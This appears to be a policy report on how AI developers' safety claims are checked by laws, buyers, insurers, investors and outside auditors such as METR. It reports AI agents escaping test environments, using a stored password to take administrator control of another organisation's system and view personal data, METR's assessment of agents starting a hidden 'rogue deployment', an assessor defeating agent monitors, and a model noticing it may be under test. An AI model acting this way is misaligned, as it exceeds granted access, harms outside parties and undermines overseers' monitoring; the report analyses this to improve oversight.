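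The other reading is that legislators have made the companies' own low standards official. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice have become law". California's audit requirement, for example, was in the vetoed SB 1047, returned in a July 2025 version of SB 53 and was dropped from the final text. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying.

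The companies' voluntary frameworks may not have caused the weak laws. Without the frameworks, legislators might have passed something stricter, or they might have had no workable model and passed nothing. Many of the same companies and experts advised on both the state laws and the EU code, so some similarity was likely anyway.

SB 53 barely sets a minimum standard. A company could probably satisfy the act with a framework as weak as the median one in SaferAI's study, if it covered the ten topics, and could raise or lower its own standards every year. The act permanently requires companies to publish a framework and penalizes them for ignoring it. This is an improvement on a promise that a company can drop without explanation, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The EU comes closer to setting a minimum, since its officials can reject a company's measures as inadequate.

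Events since SB 53 passed somewhat favour the first reading. Illinois adopted the audits that California and New York had dropped, and OpenAI now wants a tougher version of California's law. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill in December 2026 that would use "speed limits" to slow AI development and manage its risks. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside the companies building the most advanced models. Legislators removed a milder audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025, so whether this one survives will be informative.

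A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Audits under the bill might have examined OpenAI's test environment before the agents escaped from it, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of which models and developers the act covers. The act doesn't require the department to assess whether companies' frameworks reduce risk, or which company's thresholds and safeguards work best, so legislators who want to set a minimum standard will have to get that evidence elsewhere.

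## What customers, insurers and investors accept

A company that buys access to an AI model can question the developer, test the model, bargain over the contract or buy from a rival, but it can't fine the developer or make it rewrite its safety framework. Insurers can refuse cover or charge more for it, and investors can decline to invest.

### What a large buyer checks

Large companies vet AI suppliers much as they vet other software suppliers. The purchasing team asks for certificates and sends a questionnaire about security and data, lawyers negotiate the contract, and the department that wants the product tries it out.

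Customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report. The supplier hires an accounting firm to examine its controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

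ISO and IEC published a newer standard specific to AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. A certified company needs policies on AI, people responsible for them, and procedures for assessing how its systems could harm individuals and society. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The standard doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model can be, so a company that follows its own procedures can keep its certificate even if those procedures are too weak.

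| What the buyer gets | Who does the checking | What it covers about a model's dangers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm that the supplier hires | Little, though good access controls make a model harder to steal |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification firm that the supplier hires | Whether the supplier has a process for assessing harm |
| Contract | Both sides' lawyers | Bans on misuse, which bind the customer |
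| Trial | The buyer | Errors and leaks in the buyer's own work |
| System card | The developer | Weapons, hacking and models that work against their users |

The system card is the only item that covers weapons in any detail and the only one for which the developer does the checking itself.

Buyers looking after their own interests will spend their time on errors and data, even if they think the weapons chapter of a safety review is worthless. A bank that refuses to buy a model that could help someone design a virus is no safer from a pandemic, because the model is still on sale to everyone else. But if the model invents a figure in a loan file, the bank bears the loss.

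Trials are good for finding common errors. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* reports that more than 60% of nearly 18,000 business buyers surveyed, across all kinds of products, had bought some form of trial. Only a little over a third planned to move to a full version with the same provider, which means many buyers treat a trial as a real test.

If a model completes a trial of typical tasks without a serious error, the buyer can be about 95% confident that its serious-error rate is below three divided by the number of tasks. For 300 tasks, that limit is 1%. Showing with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks would take about three million tasks without one. A buyer can therefore use a trial to check everyday accuracy, but for rare failures must still rely on the supplier's word or have no assurance.

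A contract can make up for some of what the buyer can't check. In Grossman's model, a seller that is sure of its product should be willing to guarantee it. The big AI developers do promise, with exceptions, to cover business customers' costs if a copyright holder sues over an AI model's output. They promise less for other damage, and software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Grossman's buyer would take the cap as a bad sign about the product, but a developer may also want one because it can't control how customers use its AI model.

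Buyers can also limit the damage with their own procedures. Anthropic sells a version of Claude to financial advisers. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that the company emphasises human review of investment recommendations and client messages, and recommends a plan that includes audit logs. These precautions protect the adviser even if Anthropic's safety review was poor.

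### Cloud partners that test what they sell

Cloud companies have more at stake than ordinary buyers because they run other developers' models on their own machines and resell them. Microsoft added R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to its catalogue on 29 January 2025, nine days after the model's release, and said it had first put the model through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told a Senate hearing that the company had changed the model itself to remove harmful side effects.

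Microsoft did its own check instead of relying on DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had published little about safety, so Microsoft had hardly anything to rely on. Microsoft might treat a model with a 200-page system card differently. Microsoft also didn't publish detailed results, so its customers had to take its word instead of DeepSeek's.

In 2025 Microsoft also began ranking models in its catalogue on safety tests, including WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or computer attacks. Customers can use the ranking to compare developers on the same test, which they can't easily do with system cards. But a model that can answer the questions may not be able to guide someone through a weapons project. Anthropic tried to answer the harder question of whether a model can do that in its expert trials.

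### Why a bank can't take a supplier's word

Regulators limit how far a bank can rely on its suppliers. In June 2023 the three main US bank regulators issued joint guidance under which a bank remains responsible for an activity even if it pays another company to do it. The bank should investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate access to the information it needs, and keep monitoring the supplier afterwards. If the supplier withholds something, the bank should record what it couldn't find out, assess the resulting risk and consider alternatives. The guidance is not law, but examiners use it when judging how well a bank manages its risks.

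In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models, meaning mainly statistical tools for jobs such as credit scoring. They called for "effective challenge" of these models by people with the skill and independence to object. They expected suppliers to provide test results and disclose limitations, and banks to validate the models they bought for their own use. If a supplier kept its methods secret, the bank had to rely more on testing the model's output.

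A bank that followed this approach with a language model could start with the system card, but it would still have to find out how the model performs with the bank's customers. It would also have to repeat much of the work whenever the developer replaced the model.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, turned similar expectations into law. A bank's contract for a critical or important function must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect and audit the supplier. That is more access than most outsiders have, but the act is about outages and cyberattacks, so a bank has little reason to use it to examine a developer's tests for weapons risks.

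### Insurers exclude AI, or test it first

Many insurers would rather not price AI risk. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through two common kinds of business insurance, general liability, which covers injury and damage to other people, and professional liability, which covers faulty work and bad advice. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, made optional exclusions for generative AI available.

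*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, August 2026) reported 2,369 records of AI exclusions in force. No admitted product (one from an insurer that state regulators have licensed) was available to replace the lost cover. The count doesn't measure what share of businesses has lost cover, and many policies still don't mention AI. A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes.

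Exclusions will cause disputes too. Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that AI now drafts marketing material and screens job applicants. If a policy excludes any loss "arising out of" AI, an insurer could try to apply the exclusion to much of a company's ordinary work.

Insurers may exclude AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of developers' reviews. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims costing $100 million in total, and almost never more than 130 claims. Now suppose every company uses the same model, and a single flaw has a 1% chance of harming them all in a year. The average yearly cost is still $100 million, but in a year when the flaw causes harm, the insurer owes $10 billion. A better safety review could make such a year less likely, but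 any flaw that did occur could still harm all the companies at once.

Some insurers will cover AI after an independent test. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market. Armilla first assesses a customer's AI system, and the policy pays if the system's performance later falls well below the level Armilla measured. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its cover to a standard, AIUC-1, which requires an outside audit and new technical tests at least every quarter. The standard mentions catastrophic misuse, but most of it concerns faults such as leaked data, false answers and hijacked agents.

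This is the clearest case of business partners refusing to rely on a supplier's own review. Whoever pays the claims loses money if the tests are too lenient, and so has a better incentive than the auditors in Gujarat had under the old system. But the market is new, and these policies mainly cover everyday failures for companies that use or sell AI products. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can pay. Anthropic also doubted that insurers have the necessary expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

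### What Anthropic told investors

That warning comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which the company filed on 26 October 2026. A prospectus has more legal weight than a system card because US investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in it. This brings it closer than most safety documents to Grossman's and Milgrom's conditions for believable disclosure. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

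The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to warn about everything, because investors will find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. Anthropic used 93 of 335 pages for risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The length alone is weak evidence that Anthropic considers any particular risk likely.

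The legal risks Anthropic described come mostly from unsettled law. If a model's output or an agent acting on its own causes harm, customers and others could sue Anthropic for negligence, a defective product or failure to warn. It is unclear whether courts will treat an AI system as a product or a service, which could affect how much Anthropic has to pay. It is also unclear when an agent's action legally binds the company that uses it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports a further warning that the liability caps in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Customers that accepted a cap may therefore have given up less of their right to damages than they thought.

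In September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that developers or users would be liable for what they instruct an agent to do. But he asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw. In October, his agency sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for information, partly about product safety, and Anthropic disclosed the demand in the prospectus.

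The prospectus is most useful where it describes past events. Four models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error in tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and found no sign that the models were trying to evade oversight. Almazora describes these failures as previously undisclosed. If so, the prospectus disclosed safety information that Anthropic's voluntary documents had not.

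Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's IPO filing was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it "unusually candid", noting Anthropic's admission that its models' abilities could advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. They were probably using different standards. The filing is frank compared with those of other companies, few of which warn shareholders about human extinction, but mild compared with Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

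Investors also learned more about who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally be able to elect and remove a majority of the directors, but a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, investors can't rely on the trust alone to stop a reckless release.

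None of this has kept investors away. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, most of it before the public could read the prospectus. Large private investors can usually ask for information that the public never sees, so they may have done their own checks. They also have less to fear from a catastrophe than the public does, because someone who invests $1,000 can lose at most $1,000, whether the company just goes bankrupt or causes a trillion dollars of damage first.

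Investors can also lose money when safety precautions slow a company down. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for information about safety incidents, testing and governance, and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases. Anthropic recently paused training and used the time to improve security, and it warned that more pauses like this could delay revenue and help competitors.

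### The government's terms as a buyer

US federal agencies are also large customers with their own purchasing rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if it plays a main part in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. In December 2025 the office told agencies that buy language models to obtain the developer's acceptable use policy and a system card or similar document.

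Federal buyers ask for the developers' own documents by name. However, the December instructions carried out an order against "woke AI" and were meant to help agencies judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, so an agency could follow them without reading anything about biological weapons.

The Pentagon was more concerned that developers would restrict how it could use their AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, proposed a similar condition for civilian purchases.

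### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused to drop either limit.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that could endanger national security, and announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the company had to bring two cases.

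| | Case in San Francisco | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law that the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures for the time being | 8 April: appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge rules for Anthropic and blocks the designation permanently | 25 September: appeals court upholds the designation, 2–1 |

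In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim." Lin had written in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Her August ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

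The Washington appeals court gave much more weight to the department's judgment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the supply-chain law or the Constitution, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

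Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute doesn't fit a simple account of acceptance, because the customer thought the developer was being too careful. Amodei had argued that current models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to make that safety judgment itself. It had no complaint about the model's quality and had wanted to keep using it. The limit on surveillance, by contrast, concerned civil liberties and would apply however well the model worked.

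Refusing was an expensive way for Anthropic to show that it meant what it had promised. The $200 million contract was a small loss, equal to little more than 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the threat to its business with defence contractors was much larger. A developer that cared only about sales would probably have given in, so the refusal distinguishes Anthropic from such a company, as Spence's model requires, at least on these two limits.

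Other developers could draw a less encouraging lesson. Within hours of the February order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, saying that it had secured protections on the same two subjects while allowing all lawful uses. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its petition that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a related complaint about the uncertainty for contractors.

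Private buyers mostly kept using Claude. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said in March that they would keep offering it to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### What buyers say they want

The survey most directly about trust in AI suppliers comes from the Hoffman Agency, a public relations firm for technology companies. It covered 450 senior technology decision-makers in the US, Britain, France and Germany. *Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof* (Salivio, 2026) lists what they said increases their confidence in a supplier.

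| What increases confidence | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Transparent explanations of how products work | 46% |
| Customer case studies with measurable outcomes | 41% |
| Proof of real-world deployment at scale | 40% |
| Technical performance benchmarks | 37% |
| Independent third-party validation | 36% |

The 64% of buyers who didn't choose independent validation may still care about it. The shares add up to 200%, so people could choose several answers, and those who left it out may only have ranked it lower. Even with a perfectly random sample of 450, each figure could be off by almost five percentage points, so the order of the last four answers is uncertain.

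The wording of the survey's answers matters more than its margin of error. The case studies, deployments and benchmarks all concern whether a product works, and "independent third-party validation" could mean a SOC 2 report or an analyst's ranking as easily as a test for dangerous abilities. The most popular answer, an explanation, also comes from the supplier. A good explanation can help a buyer ask better questions, but even a careless supplier can write one.

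In the same survey, 78% said many AI companies make claims that are difficult to verify or compare. When claims were hard to verify, 46% said decisions took longer, 37% said their organisation favoured larger or more established suppliers, and 16% said it abandoned deals. Choosing a well-known supplier instead of checking its claims saves effort, but it favours large developers, which aren't necessarily careful.

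Yen (2026), in *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, reports a smaller survey of 123 senior managers. They wanted tools that connect to their existing systems, have specialist knowledge and carry out whole tasks without waiting for a person. They also worried about leaked data and would accept almost no errors in finance, legal work or compliance. About 70% did not measure what AI was doing for their business, and a third said their main obstacle was lack of time to research and test new tools. These buyers want AI to act more independently, which Anthropic told investors could increase its legal risk, and many of them have little capacity to check how well it works.

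All three organisations behind these surveys have a commercial interest in the subject. The Hoffman Agency, which helps companies explain their products, found that buyers want better explanations. Forrester, which sells analysis to buyers and suppliers, found that buyers turn to industry analysts. Yen invests in companies that sell AI to businesses. The findings may still be right, but each sponsor chose questions that matter to its own clients. The published results don't mention weapons or loss of control.

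### What fast-growing sales can prove

Buyers' spending suggests that they are happier than the surveys imply. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz considered a slowdown. The asset manager Invesco and several other firms joined the partner list for Anthropic's financial adviser product in the same week that the prospectus revealed the four break-outs. Businesses would surely not increase their spending this quickly if they had serious doubts about a supplier.

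This is a good argument about everyday faults, which customers notice quickly. But a company's spending is weak evidence that it believes the weapons chapter of the system card, because the company would have much the same reason to buy if it didn't.

The third quarter was also a rough test of how much buyers care about a developer's safety record. OpenAI should have lost ground to its competitors if business customers gave much weight to events like July's Hugging Face break-in, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. He attributes this to disappointment with several Claude models, problems with how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. These explanations concern performance and data, the same subjects that dominate the surveys. However, Anthropic had incidents of its own, and too much else changed to conclude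 that buyers ignored the break-in.

The totals may also reflect the choices of a few companies. Anthropic told investors that it depends on a small number of customers and distribution channels for much of its revenue, and Ortutay names SpaceX and Microsoft among the customers. Both build AI models and can test a supplier's model far more thoroughly than most businesses can, so their spending is poor evidence that they relied on Anthropic's claims.

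## What outside checking adds and what makes it credible

Few customers can test a model as thoroughly as Microsoft can, and a bank gains little by paying for tests of weapons risks. An external auditor could do that work once for everybody. Experience in other industries and the first attempts in AI suggest that outsiders should rely on the result only as far as six conditions hold:

1. The company has made a promise precise enough to check.
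2. The auditor can see the models and the records.
3. The company can't pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
4. The auditor publishes the result, even if it is bad.
5. Staff can talk to the auditor without fear for their jobs.
6. A company that fails has to change something.

METR and UK AISI have done some of the most thorough checks of AI developers so far, but each met only some of these conditions.

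### Turning a promise into a checklist

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* how an outsider could check whether a company complies with its own framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks.

A reviewer can work directly from the framework's text, but loosely worded promises leave little to check. A more thorough method is to break the framework into specific controls and look for evidence of each one. Suppose a framework promises "rigorous testing for hacking before release". The reviewer might look for records showing that the company ran the tests on the version it released, that it switched off the model's refusals during testing, and that a named executive saw the results before approving the launch.

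Whoever writes this list largely decides how strict the promise is. If the list omits "on the version it released", a company that tested only an earlier version will pass. A precise framework leaves less room for this, but the company may then be bound by a detail that made sense only for an older model.

Homewood and colleagues describe three packages that a company could choose from.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
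|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents such as organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fell short | It delays nothing | It delays certain steps until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain steps until it complies in key areas |
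| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A comprehensive review could find that a company skipped a test, ran it too late to affect the decision, or released a model without the approval its framework requires. It would miss any danger that the framework does not cover. The minimalist version would miss much more, because an accounting firm can confirm from a chart that a safety committee exists but not that it meets. Announcing such a review without its result could also mislead people into assuming that the company passed.

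Reviews can improve conduct before anyone reads the report. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. Companies must also pay fees and spend a good deal of legal and management time on reviews. Some of that burden is the same for a company of any size, so it is hardest on small developers.

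### How sure an auditor can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that verify a developer's safety claims and also judge its practices against the law and the industry's best practice, not just the developer's own rules. The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Several contributors work for organisations that might get business from such audits, including the AI Underwriting Company.

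| Level | Length and likely cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
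| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At level 1, the auditor tests the model through a remote connection and mostly takes the company's word for everything else. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of release decisions, interviews staff, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. At level 3, the auditor can look into anything and is paid by someone other than the company. At level 4, several teams assume that the company may be cheating, make unannounced inspections, and check the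 computing hardware as well as the software.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best existing practice. They recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates are very rough, but lack of money is plainly not stopping the largest developers, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

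An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer runs many models, including research prototypes and special versions for particular customers. An audit of OpenAI's flagship product would not have covered the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. A result can also go out of date when a company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter, even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. They also want auditors to assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do, when a company refuses access without a good reason.

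### Assessors with a desk in the building

Some weaknesses are visible only from inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside assessors much the same access as employees have, usually at the company's offices.

In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

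The second trial was METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in the summer. The site visit was planned for two days but grew to six as the investigators asked for clearer and fuller records. They still couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors begin with how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training. The last matters because a fault that was visible during training may leave no trace in the finished model. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An assessor who sees only the final version can't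 find out when this behavior appeared or what caused it.

They also want assessors on site permanently, because a company's internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors at every plant, and a federal bank supervisor keeps staff inside the largest banks. Amodei has committed Anthropic to a similar arrangement, in which assessors get desks, company laptops and the same permissions as its internal risk staff. Altman has also promised assessors employee-like access at OpenAI.

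Placing assessors among the staff has drawbacks. Employees can move a sensitive conversation to a channel the assessors don't see, and assessors may come to share the outlook of the people they work with every day. Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' off-site colleagues periodically review the findings.

The usual objection to giving assessors this much access is that secrets will leak. It applies most strongly to embedded assessors, who may overhear things unrelated to their work. Other industries manage this risk with escorts, logs of every file opened, bans on taking copies away, and waiting periods before an inspector can join a competitor. An assessor bound by a waiting period may be less of a threat than an ordinary employee, who might be able to join a rival at once.

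These precautions protect companies less against legal exposure. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the American bank to hand over its security consultant's report. Companies aware of this case may prefer that nobody write a candid report. Agreed procedures for handling court orders can help, but some of the risk is unavoidable because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would not reassure outsiders.

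### What METR found, and what it left out

The broadest outside check so far is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

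METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but they lacked the means to make it withstand determined efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

The warning proved fairly accurate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted far outside their permissions, and OpenAI failed to stop them in time, although the break-in was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense because OpenAI itself had launched the agents. The report had been public for about two months by then, so publication alone evidently wasn't enough to prevent such an incident.

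None of the four companies had the right to approve the report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't infer why a company is absent from a report like this, since it may never have been invited or may have left after seeing what the findings were likely to be.

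The companies could also remove confidential details, and METR noted this only where it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR disclosed these choices, so readers can allow for them, but its explanation is less comforting. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and decisions made during it. A reader replied that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

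Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep control of the text. The company could remove real secrets but not unfavorable findings. This would mean more work before each publication and some risk of telling attackers where a weakness lies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of METR's exercise, which ran from August to October 2026.

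### Who picks the auditor

METR is an example of an auditor that depends on companies it doesn't charge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR and given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use. A developer that disliked a report could stop cooperating.

In the Gujarat trial, random assignment and central payment made auditors far more honest. Nobody has set up an equivalent for AI, and the companies in the Joint Commitment will hire their own auditors by the end of December. Until independent funding exists, a developer and its auditor can take smaller precautions, such as disclosing their financial ties, agreeing the terms before work begins, rotating the people involved, and barring auditors from taking a job at the company for a year or so afterwards.

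Demis Hassabis has proposed a more ambitious solution, an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions.

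An AI version could employ well-paid specialists and update its standards faster than a legislature could. If the law required developers to belong, it would also stop them from shopping around for an easy auditor. Without such a law, a developer that lost a dispute could resign, and the body would have little more power than the chemical industry's association had over companies in its Responsible Care program.

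Size is another difference. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one with little effect on its budget. A body funded equally by six AI developers would lose about 17% of its budget by expelling one, so the expulsion would hurt the body almost as much as the company. The nuclear industry's inspectors managed with few members, but a federal regulator backed them.

Brundage and colleagues instead propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The AI equivalent would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would need fewer model testers of its own than a FINRA for AI, but it can only work once there are enough auditors to oversee.

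Surveys suggest that Americans would rather not leave safety testing to AI companies. In a 2025 Gallup survey on who should conduct the tests, 72% of adults favoured independent experts, more than favoured the government or the companies. The survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in that answer, since it is a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt to promote American leadership in technology. But "independent experts" is an appealing phrase, and people might have been less keen on experts chosen and paid by the company.

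In a 2023 YouGov poll, 82% of respondents said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, campaigns for stronger rules. The wording also encouraged people to answer "no", because regulating is normally a government's job. Someone could distrust executives as regulators and still believe a company's test results.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

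An outside evaluator depends on the company's staff for much of what it needs to know. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely staff can share that information.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper linked the dismissals to the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three denied in an open letter that they had mishandled anything, and OpenAI replied the next day.

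Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the two accounts disagree on the reason for the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a "breach of trust" and insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

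Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

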